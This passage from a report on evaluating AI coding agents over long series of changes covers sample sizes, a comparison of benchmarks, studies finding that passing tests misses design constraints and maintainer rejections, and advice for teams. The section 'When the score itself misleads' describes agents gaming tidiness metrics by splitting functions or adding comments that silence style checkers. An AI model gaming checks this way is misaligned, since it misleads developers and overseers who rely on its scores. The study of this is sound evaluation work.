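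These figures are too optimistic when tasks share a repository, because they assume that every pair is independent. If each repository supplies m pairs and their results have a correlation of ρ, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs. SWE-Maintain has about 40 pairs per repository, so even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the required sample from 1,800 pairs to about 5,300.

The actual penalty may be smaller. SWE-Maintain's published interval for the 14-point gap is only slightly wider than it would be if the pairs were independent, which implies about 2,200 pairs instead of 1,800. However, those pairs come from ten combinations of agent and model working on the same 200 later tasks. We would learn little about other software by adding an eleventh combination, so a larger study should add new repositories first.

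### How existing benchmarks compare

The table covers the requirements that differ most between the main benchmarks. All of them let agents inherit their own code.

| Benchmark or experiment | Reruns earlier tests | Same task from other code | Steps per series | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | Yes | No | 3 to 8 | Can't separate hard tasks from bad code |
| SWE-CI | Yes | No | Up to 20 rounds | The goal never changes |
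| SWE-Milestone | Yes | Yes | About 14 | A long session carries over with the code |
| Multi-step SWE | Mostly | No | 5 to 15 | Doesn't run the steps in isolation |
| CodeThread | Yes | Yes | 2 | Too short to show a trend |
| SWE-Maintain | Yes | Yes | 3 | Selects clean code instead of repairing it |
| Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin | Yes | No | 10, then a change request | The task is small and too easy |
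| BOBA | Yes | Yes | 20 | Doesn't separate untidy code from faulty code |

SWE-Maintain has the clearest check for chance differences, and the study by Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin has the clearest surprise request. Both also record what the agents spent, as does SlopCodeBench. Combining these features with BOBA's longer series would come close to the full design. It would still not measure the hours people spend reviewing and repairing code, because agents do all the later work in these benchmarks.

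### What passing tests leaves out

Tests can't check every rule that developers want followed in a project. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched code review discussions for design constraints, which are rules that limit how a developer may solve a problem. For example, a project might require a method to pass errors to its caller instead of handling them itself. They built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, that links 1,787 of these constraints to 495 issues in six projects.

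One issue concerned duplicate database results in Django, a framework for building websites. A developer fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, and the project accepted the fix because it passed the tests. Developers later found that it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database and removed it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro wrote the same `distinct()` fix, which passed every test in the benchmark.

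Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied its constraints. On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, the agents passed the tests 70 to 77 percent of the time, but only 33 to 43 percent of their patches counted as satisfying the constraints. The second range understates compliance because it includes patches with no applicable constraints and counts them as failures. Without those patches, the range is 43 to 54 percent.

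Passing the tests was only very weakly associated with compliance, at most 0.12 for any agent on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors by the model judges could have hidden a somewhat stronger link, since human experts disagreed with their verdicts about one time in five.

Yu and colleagues found that some of the developers' accepted patches also broke relevant constraints, but they don't report how many. Their study shows that tests miss design faults, but not that agents commit more of them than people do. Giving agents the constraints helped only somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37 to 31 percent, and most agents passed fewer tests after revising their patches.

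Newer models also break instructions that tests don't check. In *ANCHOR* (2026), the best system, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, met every scored requirement in only 19 percent of tasks. But most failures involved the order of work, tool use or reporting, so they are weaker evidence about code quality.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A more direct check is to have a project's maintainers review the agents' changes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged.

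The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Test scores and maintainers' decisions differed by 24 points on average. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, but others concerned code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

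The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 80 percent, and METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Neither study measures decay, since each patch starts from the developers' code. But the same method would work for a long series of agent changes. Maintainers could review early and late changes from the series, mixed in random order with human changes. METR also asked maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves. Asking those questions throughout the series would supply the missing measure of human effort.

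### When the score itself misleads

An agent can easily improve scores for tidy code without making the code better. In the earlier example with three functions, only function C had a complexity above 10. Splitting it into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would cut erosion from 0.54 to 0, even if a reader still had to follow the same logic. An agent could also add comments that make a style checker skip certain lines. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin didn't count such comments separately, so they can't rule out that these comments caused some of the improvement in style warnings.

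Erosion is also a poor target because it predicts little. In SlopCodeBench, its correlation with passing the next checkpoint was −0.02, compared with −0.21 for line count. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for line count. An evaluation should therefore judge the agent by later problems, such as failed checkpoints and higher costs, and treat tidiness as a possible explanation for them.

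Reusing tasks also makes other scores less reliable. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, warns against using the same tasks to improve an agent, choose its best version and report its performance, because the agent may only be adapting to the evaluator. Keeping the final change request out of development would reduce this risk.

A model's training data may also include a public project's later fixes, which can inflate an agent's scores and bias a paired test. SlopCodeBench avoids much of this problem with handwritten tasks. Researchers who want real projects could use private ones or changes made after the model's training cutoff.

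Hidden tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes this risk in tests from pull requests, which developers wrote to check one particular change. An agent with a different but valid design then fails, and the evaluation may record its code as damaged. METR found a valid patch that the tests rejected for only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, but all the issues came from a benchmark that people had already screened for such tests. Even rare errors matter more in a long series, where one unfair test can fail the agent at every later step. Testing only what a user can observe reduces the risk, and so does checking that the tests accept a second correct solution with a different design.

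Replacing tests with a model judge introduces other errors. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had a model rate how well finished packages handled a set of typical tasks. Many packages got nearly perfect ratings although they let contractors use new methods that changed data. The judge saw only the results of the chosen tasks, none of which used the new methods. It also saw which tasks had worked earlier, and this may have influenced its ratings.

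Human checks of a model judge can also be too generous. The human auditor who checked CodeThread's labels for behavioural drift saw the model's label and reasoning before deciding whether the label was correct. Asking experts for their own labels before showing them the model's would be slower but more convincing.

### What a team can track

A team can't run its project twice, once with agents and once without, but it can still collect much of the same evidence. The most useful step is to run the tests from all earlier requests after every agent change, as Pan and colleagues recommend. The team should record when a working test first fails and how long it stays broken. It could also trace each bug fix to the change that made it necessary, even if the fix is in a file that change didn't touch.

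Cost is easier to interpret per finished request than per line of code, because agents can add lines for very little money. That cost should include the hours people spend reviewing, correcting and explaining the work. Recording how many files each change touches is also useful, since a rise may mean that related code has spread out. Measures of duplication and complexity can show where to look for decay, as long as nobody rewards the agent for lowering them.

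A team could also repeat a small experiment every few months. It would pick a change that hasn't been made in the project yet and have the same version of an agent attempt it several times in an old snapshot and several times in the current code. If the agent needs more work or fails more often in the current code, that is a warning, and a developer can look for the reason. It doesn't prove decay, because the code may simply have grown.

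Small teams will still struggle to see gradual trends. If the share of changes that need a later fix rises from 10 to 15 percent, a team would need about 680 changes in each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. A team with fewer changes will probably learn more from reading the individual failures than from the overall rate.
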